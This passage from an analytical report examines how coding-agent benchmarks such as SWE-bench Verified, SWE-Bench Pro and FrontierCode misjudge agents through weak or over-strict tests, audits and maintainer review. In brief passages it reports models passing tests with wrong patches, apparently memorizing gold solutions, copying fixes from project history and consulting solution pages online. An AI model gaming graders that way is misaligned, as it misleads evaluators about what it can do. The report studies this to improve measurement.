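Some of these misses may have happened because the agents stopped looking too soon. In a small follow-up with 45 samples, GPT-5.5 touched a relevant file in 51% of them when given no files to start from. Giving it files chosen by a search program raised this to 80%, but even randomly chosen irrelevant files raised it to 73%. With the random files, it averaged 8.5 tool calls, up from 3.7. Each condition had only one run per sample, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

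A miss rate of 27–35% should not be applied to SWE-bench tasks. Qin and Xie removed the exact paths of relevant files from the questions, and their labels may omit other useful files. They also did not measure whether an agent that found the right file could then write a working patch.

The task Fattha and colleagues studied, predicting which files a fix will change, is closer to SWE-bench. They used 105 issues from qutebrowser, Open Library and the automation tool Ansible. For 83 of them, the fix changed at least two files, not counting tests, changelogs and build files.

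Claude Haiku 4.5 had an F1 score of 0.199 when given only the issue text. It scored 0.598 when it could explore the repository by running Python code over many turns, and 0.677 in a better harness. Purpose-built search tools helped slightly, though the gain could have been due to chance. Using a team of agents that each specialised in one part of the repository did not help. Codex with the larger model GPT-6.1 Terra scored 0.751.

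The large gain from exploration shows that most of these issues do not reveal which files are needed. No system found the complete set of files for more than half of the issues, or for more than 38% of the 83 multi-file ones. The original Pro tasks are probably easier to search, because they include the requirements and interface section, whereas this study used only their problem statements.

New files and prose documentation were the hardest to predict. Codex listed 23% of the documentation files that changed in one set of Ansible issues, compared with 91% in qutebrowser, where most of those files were the generated help page. A benchmark that scores only tests would usually miss these omissions, since a patch can pass without updating a user guide.

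### Should a benchmark score the search?

One argument for scoring only the final patch is that users want working code and rarely care which files the agent read. A navigation score can also penalise a valid solution. *Small Agents with Semantic Search* (2026), for example, turns SWE-bench Lite into a search test in which the correct answers are the files the developers changed. An agent that found a good fix in a different file would score zero. Recall alone can also reward indiscriminate searching, since an agent can raise it by opening as many files as possible.

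Models that solve the same task tend to change the code in the same places. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the patches for 350 tasks that at least two models had solved. The patches for each task always had at least one changed function in common, and in 93.7% of tasks they changed exactly the same functions. However, these were the easier tasks, and harder ones may allow more varied solutions.

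The main argument for also scoring navigation is that runs with the same failing score can fail for very different reasons. Kim and colleagues analysed 16,758 runs and sorted the failures by the point at which the agent went wrong. They counted an agent as having "missed the files" if it opened fewer than half of the files that the gold patch changes, and they applied the same cut-off to reading and editing functions. The table shows SWE-agent's failures on Verified and on a checked subset of SWE-PolyBench.

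| Where the agent went wrong | GPT-5, Verified | GPT-5, PolyBench | Qwen3-8B, Verified | Qwen3-8B, PolyBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the files | 6.7% | 18.8% | 41.1% | 99.2% |
| Opened the files but missed the functions | 4.3% | 41.3% | 11.1% | 0.6% |
| Saw the functions but edited elsewhere | 20.9% | 8.7% | 2.4% | 0.3% |
| Edited the right functions but wrote a wrong patch | 68.1% | 31.2% | 45.5% | 0.0% |

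On Verified, GPT-5 rarely failed because it could not find the code to edit. On PolyBench, 60% of its failures came before it had seen the right functions. A developer trying to improve the agent would therefore work on different things depending on the benchmark, but could not tell this from the overall scores.

These figures probably understate how often poor navigation causes failure. Kim and colleagues' answer key contains only the code that the gold patch changes, an average of 1.4 files and 2.1 functions. If an agent edits the right function badly because it never read a related file, its failure is counted in the last row.

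Giving agents the right location shows more directly how much the search matters. In *Beyond Localization* (2026), three repair systems attempted the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite with and without this help. The number solved rose from 84 to 121, from 88 to 129 and from 98 to 117. Even with the location, every system failed more than half of the tasks. *SHERLOC* (2026) reports a smaller gain, averaging 5.95 points, when repair agents received a separate search agent's findings. This average counts only the best version of the search agent in each comparison.

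Whether the final patch works should remain the main score, because good navigation is useful only if it leads to a working change. But benchmarks should publish navigation results alongside it. Run logs usually record which files an agent opened, so extra measures can take little work to add. For example, *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) reports the first step at which a run reaches a file that the gold patch changes. Reporting one-file and multi-file tasks separately would take even less work, since it requires only the gold patches. Labels for the code an agent needs to read would be more informative than either, but they take a lot of work to produce. Labelling *ContextBench* took six of its authors and a group of other developers four months.

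## Do the tests accept right solutions and reject wrong ones?

Developers who write tests for a pull request can read the new code and discuss it with each other, so the tests only need to check that this code works and catch later edits that break it. A benchmark uses the same tests to grade agents that have seen neither the code nor the discussion. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a July 2026 audit of SWE-Bench Pro, gives this mismatch as one reason such tests are often too strict.

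The tests can be too lenient or too strict. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that a fail-to-pass test is only known to fail on the base commit and pass with the gold patch. A wrong patch can pass if the test checks just one example of the required behaviour, and a right patch can fail if the test depends on a function name or message from the developers' code.

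The task `mwaskom__seaborn-3010` has a test that is too lenient. To resolve the issue, a curve-fitting function must handle missing values in its two inputs, x and y. In the developers' test, both inputs have missing values. One agent's patch removed the missing values from x and y separately, then raised an error if the two lists no longer had the same length. The patch passed, but a user with missing values only in x would get the error. *UTBoost* exposed the mistake by adding a test for that case.

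### How the two errors change a score

Suppose an agent truly solves a share s of the tasks. The verifier rejects a share b of its correct patches (the false rejection rate) and accepts a share a of its wrong ones (the false acceptance rate). The correct patches that pass add s(1 − b) to the score, and the wrong ones that pass add (1 − s)a:

observed score = s(1 − b) + (1 − s)a.

If s = 0.70, b = 0.10 and a = 0.05, the score is 0.63 + 0.015 = 0.645, so an agent that solves 70% of the tasks scores 64.5%. The table changes one of the values s, b and a at a time.

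| Situation (invented figures) | s | b | a | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong agent | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.645 |
| Weak agent, same tests | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.220 |
| Strong agent, only the strict tests repaired | 0.70 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.715 |
| Strong agent, only the lenient tests repaired | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.630 |
| Strong agent that guesses or remembers most of the names the tests need | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.701 |

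The same tests understate the strong agent's score and overstate the weak one's, so a true gap of 50 points shrinks to 42.5. In general, the tests multiply the gap between two agents by 1 − a − b, provided the tests' error rates are the same for both agents. False rejections lower scores more as agents improve, because there are more correct patches to reject, and in this example a perfect agent would score only 90%.

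Repairing only the lenient tests moves the strong agent's score further from its true value, because the wrong solutions that passed had offset some of the right ones that were rejected. The last row shows how two equally capable agents can score 5.6 points apart.

The rate a is the share of wrong patches that pass the tests, which differs from the share of passing patches that are wrong. In the first row, a is 5%, but only 0.015 / 0.645, or 2.3%, of the passing patches are wrong. Most studies of false acceptance start from patches that passed, so they report the second share.

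### Correct patches that SWE-bench Verified rejects

For its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI chose the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too strict. They required details of the developers' implementation that a correct patch could lack.
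- In 18.8%, the tests checked features that the instruction did not describe.
- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

The task `pylint-dev__pylint-4551` has tests that are too strict. A user wanted pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python classes, to read the type hints in the code. The developers' solution included a new function called `get_annotation`, and their test file begins by importing it:

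```
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

The issue does not contain that name. If an agent puts the same logic in a function with another name, or adds no new function, Python stops at this line and none of the tests in the file run. SWE-bench's filter for naming errors missed this task.

In the task `sympy__sympy-18199`, the tests cover fixes that the agent isn't asked to make. The function `nthroot_mod` looks for values of x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. The issue is that it misses the root x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. The developers' pull request fixed this and two other issues with the function, and its tests cover all three, but the benchmark gives the agent only the text of this one. OpenAI found that models often made the requested fix correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

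The 59.4% figure covers only the tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model kept failing them. Unfair tests are bound to be common among such tasks. The figure amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of all 500. The 362 tasks outside the audit probably include few whose tests reject every reasonable solution, since o3 solved them consistently. They could still have tests that are too lenient, which an audit of failures would not find.

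Sixteen percent is still well above the 5–10% of tasks that Brand and Denain estimated were flawed in June 2025. They examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five leading agents had solved, and judged 14 invalid. If that rate holds for all 85, about 6% of the benchmark is flawed. If it also holds for tasks that only one or two agents had solved, the share is 10%. OpenAI's figure is probably better, because OpenAI reviewed more than three times as many tasks and had at least six engineers review each one.

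However, maintainers working with the research group METR found a valid patch that the tests had rejected in only one of 27 issues. The sample is small, but the result fits the idea that false rejections are concentrated in a minority of tasks.

If no agent could pass any of the 82 flawed tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The record at the time of the audit was 80.9%, so differences between the leading models by then depended heavily on those tasks. Some models do pass a few of them, and OpenAI's contamination probes suggest this is partly because the models memorized the developers' solutions during training.

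### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped using Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro. The best score on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI then audited those tasks too.

An automated filter read each task's instruction, its tests and models' attempts to solve it, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI reviewed these in two ways:

- Agents built on its Codex harness investigated each flagged task in its own repository. They could run tests and look at nearby code to see whether a missing detail was really impossible to infer. After several independent passes, a researcher read the agents' summaries and made the final decision. This review judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the public set.
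- Five software engineers examined each flagged task. They formed an opinion from the instruction, the tests and the gold patch before they looked at the automated analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%.

Both reviews sorted the faults into four types: tests that are too strict, instructions that omit something the tests require, instructions that point towards the wrong behaviour, and tests that cover too little of the requested change. Their results differed most on the last type. It was the fault engineers named most often for 9.4% of the public tasks, against 4.1% in the agent-assisted review.

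OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation, five months after making it.

Other audits of the same 731 tasks led to very different numbers of corrections. According to *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), a corrected edition called SWE-Bench Pro Verified started from 119 tasks that users had publicly reported and revised 102 of them, 75 because the tests were too narrow. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* removed 89 tasks and repaired 391, together about two-thirds of the benchmark.

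Much of this variation comes from what each audit counts as a fault. The checks for V2, for example, also looked for missing test files and for instructions that copied details from the solution. A task can need such a repair even if a good agent would have passed it. The total of 480 is therefore a better measure of how much work the benchmark needed than of how many scores were wrong.

### How did a model reach 80.3%?

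If 30% of a benchmark's tasks are broken, a model may still be able to score above 70%, because "broken" includes tasks that are too easy to pass as well as ones that are too hard. The maximum would be 70% only if all the broken tasks were impossible.

A score of 80.3% means passing 587 of the 731 tasks. The engineers judged 482 tasks sound. Even if the model passed all of those, it must also have passed at least 105 broken ones. About 69 tasks had low test coverage as their most common fault, and an incomplete patch might pass those. That leaves at least 36 passes on tasks with other faults. The same calculation with the agent-assisted review's figures leaves at least 26.

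Lenient tests are therefore only part of the answer. Some of the remaining tasks are hard to pass but not impossible. An agent might guess the required function name from the project's habits, or remember it. The added requirements may also help by describing the solution. A few passes came from fixes that some models copied from the project's history. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped Pro after finding this, as The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports.

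A LessWrong forum post, *swe bench pro is even worse*, had warned about lenient tests the day after OpenAI recommended Pro. Its writer audited 100 random tasks with the help of the model Claude and found that lenient tests were the most common grading problem. One task, from the forum software NodeBB, is to let users register with an invitation token and no email address. Both of its tests supply an email address, so neither checks the new feature.

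The post also describes a task whose tests require a wrong answer. The project flipt had an operator that should return true when a value is not in a list. The developers accidentally made it do the opposite, and their test contained the same mistake. The test checks whether 3 is absent from a list of 5, 3.14159 and 4, and expects "false". The developers later corrected the code, but the benchmark kept the old test, so an agent that follows the instruction fails.

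The post is weaker evidence than OpenAI's review by five engineers because it relies heavily on one model's reading of the tasks. But anyone can check these two examples, and both OpenAI reviews also found tests with low coverage. A commenter on the post reported auditing the whole set and finding 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. The upper end of that range is too high if "unsolvable" means that no agent can pass, since one model failed only 19.7% of the tasks.

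### Wrong patches that pass

Researchers look for false acceptances by checking passing patches in another way, such as reading them. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual analysis that found 12.75% of 251 patches produced by SWE-agent with GPT-4 were wrong but still passed.

Running the rest of the project's own tests, which SWE-bench leaves out, needs less judgement. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran every test file in each repository on 877 passing patches by three agents on SWE-bench Verified, excluding unreliable tests and those that check only coding style. On average, 7.8% of the patches failed a test that the gold patch passed, which means they broke behaviour that the developers already tested. Counting these patches as failures lowered the agents' scores by 3.8 to 5.2 points.

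A patch can pass all of these tests and still be wrong. Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff to look for differences in behaviour between an agent's patch and the gold patch. It finds a function that leads to the changed code, shows a language model both patches and asks it to write a test that passes with one but fails with the other. It then runs each test 20 times with each patch to filter out unreliable tests. PatchDiff found a difference for 29.6% of the passing patches.

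A difference doesn't prove that a patch is wrong, so the researchers inspected 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and four right, and could not decide on the other 51.

One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, the algebra library. Creating a point with automatic evaluation turned off wrongly raised an error about imaginary coordinates. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, so the library would then accept points that did have imaginary coordinates. The developers had corrected the check instead.

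The undecided patches mostly involved details that the issues left open. In one Matplotlib task, users could not save a figure because it held an object that Python cannot store. The agent's patch left that object empty after the figure was reloaded, while the gold patch kept it available, and the issue doesn't specify which behaviour users need.

From this sample, Wang and colleagues estimate that at least 11.0% of passing patches are wrong, which would inflate the scores by about six points. This estimate counts every undecided patch as correct, and if all the undecided patches were wrong, the figure would be about 31%. Much of this uncertainty comes from vague instructions, and generating more tests would not remove it.

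*UTBoost* also compares patches with the gold patch. GPT-4o wrote additional tests, and two of the researchers reviewed each case where an agent's patch and the gold patch gave different results. They found 26 tasks in Verified with inadequate tests. Of the 584 agent patches that had passed those tasks, 92 were wrong.

They also found errors in SWE-bench's test-log parsers. In one Django task, the log printed a test's name on one line and its result on the next, after a short description. The parser recorded the description, "Regression for #9362", as the test's name. Such mistakes affected the lists of tests for 271 of the 500 tasks. Correcting them exposed more wrong passes, bringing the total to 169.

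The corrections changed 11 of the 45 places in the Verified ranking and 18 of the 44 in SWE-bench Lite, so most places stayed the same. Amazon's agent had led Verified with 55.0%, ahead of one called devlo with 54.2%, but both fell to 53.6%. Small leads like this one can easily come from weak tests.

### How strong should the tests be?

A newer study, *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), found much larger effects. Its system first finds code that the gold patch affects and writes tests to run any parts that the existing tests miss. A model then writes "mutants", versions of the gold patch that contain subtle mistakes but still pass the old tests. If a mutant also passes the new tests, the system writes another test to catch it.

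The researchers applied the new tests to 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading agents on Verified. The tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%, and half of the 500 tasks had at least one rejected patch. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. The rank correlation between the agents' old and new scores was 0.82. When Yu and colleagues ran *UTBoost*'s tests on the same patches, those tests rejected only 105, and the correlation was 0.98.

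Yu and colleagues treat all 2,184 rejected patches as wrong, but some of the new tests may be too strict. When they first inspected the tests, they found 53 tasks where the new tests required details specific to the gold patch, and they corrected those. Leaving out those 53 tasks reduces the number of rejected patches to 1,683.

Some of the remaining tests are also debatable. One task is to change how Django passes a database password to another program. The gold patch converts the password to text first. A new test uses a number as the password, and 25 agents' patches fail because they don't convert it. A careful programmer might well have added the conversion, but the issue as summarised in the paper doesn't require it. An engineer auditing this test by OpenAI's rules might call the conversion an unstated requirement.

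The system uses models to judge whether each mutant is equivalent to the gold patch, and counts those that aren't as mistakes. These judgements matched a person's on 98 of 100 samples. But a patch that behaves differently from the gold patch can still do what the issue asks, and Wang and colleagues could not decide whether two-thirds of the differing patches in their study were correct. The true share of wrong passes on Verified is therefore probably between their 11% and the 20% that Yu and colleagues report, although the two studies looked at different agents.

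These percentages are easy to misread because each has a different denominator, and Wu and colleagues warn against pooling them.

| Study | Passing patches examined | What counts as wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 877, from three agents | Fails the project's other tests | 7.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | The same 877 | Also includes an estimate from manual inspection | 11.0% |
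| *UTBoost* | 584, all on 26 tasks with weak tests | Fails a new test, confirmed by reviewers | 15.7% |
| *UTBoost*'s tests, rerun by Yu and colleagues | 11,041, from 30 agents | Fails a new test | 1.0% |
| Yu and colleagues | The same 11,041 | Fails a new test, after corrections | 19.8% |

The same method gives 15.7% when the sample includes only tasks with known weaknesses and about 1% when it includes every task.

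The formula makes the other figures comparable. If the old tests had rejected no correct patches, the top agent in *SWE-ABS* would have solved 62.2% of the tasks and failed 37.8%. The old tests passed its wrong patches on 16.6% of the tasks, so a, the share of wrong patches that pass, would be 0.166 / 0.378, or 0.44. The estimate from Wang and colleagues gives about 0.13, or roughly one wrong patch in eight.

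Harder tasks don't necessarily have better tests. Yu and colleagues also tried their system on 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro that at least one agent had passed, and scores on those tasks fell by an average of 16.5 points.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, turned lessons from such faults into a list of checks for any benchmark that tests agents. It has three parts:

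- Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if, and only if, it has the ability that the benchmark is supposed to measure. The checks include fixing software versions, keeping the answers away from the agent and running a reference solution.
- Outcome validity means that the verifier reports success if, and only if, the agent has completed the task. In the formula, this is the case where a and b are both zero.
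- Benchmark reporting covers what the makers publish, such as known flaws, estimates of their effect and measures of statistical uncertainty.

For benchmarks graded by unit tests, the checklist recommends that people review the tests and that the benchmark's makers measure the tests' quality, for example by coverage (the share of the code that the tests run).

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten with reporting. One of the worst errors was in τ-bench, where agents handle customer requests. 38% of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible and the correct response is to change nothing, so an agent that did nothing passed them. ExpertCrowd-SWE's requirement that an untouched repository score 0 would catch this kind of error.

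The checklist helps find problems that makers overlooked, but it does not measure how much each problem matters, because each item counts for one point whether it affects one task or all of them. Coverage is also a weak guide to test quality, because a test can run a line of code without checking that the result is right. In *SWE-ABS*, the first version of the new tests exposed wrong patches on 190 tasks. Adding tests to improve coverage raised that number only to 198, while adding tests aimed at mutants raised it to 251.

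### What the remedies cost

One remedy is to write tests that check only behaviour a user can observe. Such tests can accept any design that works, which reduces false rejections. Adding more of them can also reduce false acceptances. Yu and colleagues give an example from Astropy, an astronomy library. A generated test required an error message to match the gold patch's word for word. The revised test looks only for "expected", "found" and a few other key words, including the names of the two columns. It accepts different wording, but it would also accept a message that swapped the two columns. Making a test less strict usually adds some risk of accepting a wrong solution.

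Generating tests is cheap. *UTBoost* cost about $1.60 per task and *SWE-ABS* about $2.50, or $1,250 for all 500 tasks in Verified. Having people check that the new tests are fair is more expensive. Running all of a project's existing tests avoids this work, and Wang and colleagues recommend it as the default, but it takes longer and someone has to exclude the unreliable tests.

Behavioural tests also need a clear definition of the right behaviour. ProgramBench uses an existing program as the reference. Even so, Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* introduces a new set of 50 tasks with extra checks for fairness, duplicate tests and ways to cheat.

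Another remedy is to add the missing function names and requirements to the instructions, which makes a strict test fairer without changing it. Writing these additions takes skilled people, and the additions can easily give away too much of the solution. In the LessWrong audit, the most common problem overall was requirements that described details of the gold patch which no test checked. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* treats very long requirements as a warning sign because they often copied the reference patch. Buchanan and colleagues preferred to change the tests in Terminal-Bench because of this risk. Clearer instructions also don't fix lenient tests.

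The makers can also repair or remove the faulty tasks, but they must find them first. OpenAI's audit of Verified took at least 828 reviews by engineers, and its audit of Pro took 1,430. Language models can do some of this work, but they are better at judging instructions than tests. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* reports that one automated auditor agreed with the majority of human reviewers on 87.3% of tasks when judging whether the issue was clear, but on only 68.5% when judging the tests. Counting flags also makes such tools look better than they are, because a tool may flag a faulty task for the wrong reason. In one comparison, counting flags overstated the share of known defects found by up to 54 percentage points.

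Removing a flawed task is simpler than repairing it, but it shrinks the benchmark and can make it easier, as the original screening of Verified did. Repairing the task keeps it in the benchmark, but old scores no longer apply. With either method, auditors need to examine passes as well as failures. If they examine only failures, they will correct tests that are too strict but miss those that are too lenient, which will raise scores.

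Once an audit is done, publishing its result for each task takes little extra work. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every ranking should include these results and a second score that counts only the tasks that passed review. OpenAI published its overall findings on Pro but not its verdict on each task, so other researchers cannot use its audit to recalculate a model's score without the broken tasks.

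## Would maintainers merge a patch that passes?

A maintainer reviewing a pull request wants code that works, follows the project's conventions, leaves unrelated files alone and is easy for the next person to edit. Tests of behaviour check little beyond whether the code works, so a maintainer may still send back a patch that works perfectly.

### METR's blind review

In March 2026, METR published a study of how often maintainers would merge patches that pass. It recruited four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues, and 265 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests.

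The patches came from Epoch AI's runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR uploaded each one to a private copy of the project on GitHub and asked a maintainer to accept it or request changes, as in normal work. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. As allowances for the agents, METR deleted their leftover debugging files and told the maintainers not to object to missing tests.

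The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the developers' own patches, chosen at random. The projects had merged all of them years earlier, but the maintainers accepted only 68%. Many of the rejected patches were probably close to mergeable, since the maintainers rated the average human patch as about 90% of the way there.

METR treats the 68% as the best score a patch writer could expect from these reviewers and divides each model's acceptance rate by it. A model with 34% of its patches accepted therefore gets an adjusted rate of 50%. Patches that failed the tests count as rejected. On average, the adjusted rate was 24.2 percentage points below the automated score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

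Together, the two gaps imply that about 58% of the attempts passed the tests and that maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. Before adjustment, maintainers accepted roughly 40% of the AI patches that passed, compared with 68% of the human ones. METR says about half of the passing patches would not be merged even after the adjustment, though these averages put the share slightly above 40%.

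The 68% is rough because it comes from only 47 patches. Sampling error alone could put the true rate anywhere from about 55% to 81%, which would make the adjusted gap about 16 to 30 points. METR's standard error doesn't include this uncertainty. Even so, the gap would disappear only if the true rate were about 40%, so the main finding is secure.

### Why the maintainers said no

For each rejection, the maintainers chose a main reason: the patch didn't fix the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was poor. In the first two cases, the tests accepted an incorrect patch. But a patch rejected for poor quality may do exactly what the issue asks, which helps explain why METR's gap is much larger than the estimates that 11–20% of passing patches are wrong.

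The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also had more that passed the tests without fixing the issue. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but its acceptance rate was barely higher because maintainers objected to the quality of many of the extra passing patches. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly in code quality. GPT-5 was well behind the Anthropic models in code quality.

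METR also tested whether the gap between the automated score and the adjusted acceptance rate is growing. The acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score (standard error 5.5), which is only weak evidence that the gap is growing. Among models that were the best available when released, the difference was 4.1 points a year (standard error 12.1), so there may be no trend. On scikit-learn, the gap seemed to shrink.

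The study has other limits, most of which METR points out. It covers one harness and small changes, averaging about 17 lines in the human patches. Its newest model dates from late 2025, and current models may write much better code. The maintainers reviewed patches without continuous integration, the automatic checks that a project runs on every proposed change. They may have recognised some of the old human patches, which would raise the human acceptance rate and make the gap look larger than it is.

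The agents also had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a reviewer comments. METR thinks better prompting and feedback could fix many of the quality problems, and it doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code. The study is strong evidence that a score of 60% didn't mean an agent could close 60% of issues unaided, but it doesn't show how much help the agent would have needed.

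### Why so few valid patches among the failures?

The other 31 AI patches had failed the tests, and METR found a valid patch among them for only one of 27 issues. OpenAI's audits, by contrast, found many tasks whose tests could reject valid solutions.

The two results are compatible because they measure different things. OpenAI's engineers asked whether a task's tests could reject some reasonable solution, and METR's maintainers asked whether a particular failed patch was good enough to merge. Even when a task's tests are unfair, a particular patch that fails them may be wrong. The maintainers' standard was also higher. If the tests failed a patch that fixed the issue in clumsy code, OpenAI's rules would count that as a false rejection, but METR's would not if the maintainer disliked the code.

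The samples differ too. OpenAI's audit of Verified covered only tasks that a strong model kept failing, and METR's three projects don't include Django or SymPy, the largest sources of SWE-bench tasks. The estimate of one in 27 is also imprecise, and the true share could be as high as 19%. METR's result is a good reason to doubt that unfair tests explain most failures, but it can't show that unfair tests are rare across the benchmark.

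### FrontierCode: writing the review down in advance

Having maintainers review every new model's patches would be slow and expensive. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, instead asked maintainers to turn their standards into grading criteria that a program can apply. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version of the resulting benchmark, released in June, which has 150 tasks from 36 open-source repositories. More than 20 developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task.

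The tasks come from chains of related pull requests and from free-form requests. Their descriptions are about a third as long as SWE-Bench Pro's, so the agent has to work out more of what the maintainer wants. The agent receives the project's guidelines on testing, formatting and style, which partly addresses METR's concern about prompting.

A task's rubric, or list of grading criteria, can combine several kinds of check:

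| What it checks | Method | Passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Run hidden tests | All of them pass |
| Behaviour, where many designs are valid | A model adapts the tests or the application code to the agent's design, then the tests run | The adapted tests pass |
| Build, style checks and existing features | Run a command | It finishes without an error |
| The agent's own tests | Run them on the base commit | They fail |
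| Scope | Check which files changed and by how much, sometimes with a model's help | The change stays within set limits |
| Code quality | A model reads the patch and scores it against a written criterion | The score reaches a threshold |

A model can adapt the tests to a patch to reduce false rejections. In the pylint task from SWE-bench Verified, it could replace `get_annotation` in the tests with whatever the agent called its function, so that the tests check the function's behaviour. But the model might change too much, for example by loosening a test or by editing the application code in a way that repairs the agent's mistake.

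The check on the agent's own tests is simpler. They should fail on the old code. For the Django username task, a useful new test would try a name with a trailing newline, and that test would fail on the old code. But a test that just calls a function the agent added would fail there too, so passing this check doesn't by itself show that a test is good.

Some criteria are blockers, and the maintainer would refuse a patch that failed one. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other patch scores the weighted share of the criteria it meets. ExpertCrowd-SWE would only cap the score of a patch that fails a blocker.

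Cognition also records a pass rate, the share of runs that clear every blocker. It is a closer measure of whether a maintainer would merge the patch than the average score is, and it can never be lower than that score. For example, if passing patches earn 85% of the available weight on average, a score of 45% means that 53% of runs passed.

### A blocker that no user would notice

One published task comes from a C++ project called jsonschema. The agent must create a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that prints warnings to the standard error stream with the prefix "warning:", and use it for every warning in the codebase. Some warnings run over several lines. The maintainer wants the whole message to go through the new function:

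```
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n"
              << "Second line\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through it:

```
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n";
std::cerr << "Second line\n";
```

Both versions print the same text in the same place, so either would pass a test of the output. But if someone later makes `LOG_WARNING()` write to a file, the second version will still send half of each message to the screen. The maintainer made this a blocker, so Opus 4.8's patches scored zero.

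The maintainer's objection is sensible, and tests often miss this sort of problem. It is less clear that the problem deserves a zero, because a reviewer would normally leave a one-line comment and the author would fix it in a minute. FrontierCode doesn't give the agent a chance to revise its patch.

### The first scores depended on the subset

Lu and colleagues ran each model five times at every reasoning-effort setting and reported the average from the best setting. Claude Opus 4.8 led with 13.4% on Diamond, the 50 hardest tasks, followed by GPT-5.5 with 6.3%.

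The 13.4% is a poor measure of how often Opus 4.8 wrote mergeable code, because it covers only the hardest third of the tasks. The model scored 34.3% on Main, the 100 hardest tasks, and 51.8% on all 150. Since the sets are nested, these scores imply that Opus 4.8 averaged about 55% on the middle 50 tasks and 87% on the easiest 50, if the best setting was the same for each set.

### What version 2.0 changed

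Version 1.1 of FrontierCode dropped the Diamond set from its reported results. It also gives a score of zero to runs that used the internet unfairly, such as by consulting a page with the solution, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

The October release changed the benchmark more. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes tasks from 55% more repositories than version 1.1, and the tasks include security fixes and performance work. The average reference solution changes 67% more files and 89% more lines, and the tasks have 43% more blocking criteria.

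Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness, which Cognition defines as meeting requirements that an agent should be able to infer from the request and the code. For example, a request may report a bug in one place when a similar function nearby has the same bug. If Grosse's report had mentioned only Django's ASCII username class, a thorough agent would have checked the Unicode class too.

This is close to what OpenAI's auditors counted as a fault in SWE-bench Verified, where some tests checked features that the instruction didn't describe. The difference is whether a competent developer could have worked out the requirement from the repository, and people will sometimes disagree about that. Thoroughness can also conflict with the scope criteria, since an agent that repairs a neighbouring function changes code that nobody asked it to. In a fair task, the surrounding code has to make clear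 whether the maintainer would prefer thoroughness or a narrow change.

Cognition published these scores at launch, with each model at its best reasoning setting:

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
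| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 49.1%, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports.

The gap between the best and worst of these eight models grew from 10.7 points on version 1.1 to 27.8 points on version 2.0. Adding blockers lowers scores by itself, so the lower scores don't mean that the models write worse code than the old version suggested. An agent that meets each blocker 95% of the time, independently of the others, would meet all of them in 60% of runs on a task with ten blockers and in 49% on a task with 14.

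### How far can we trust the grading?

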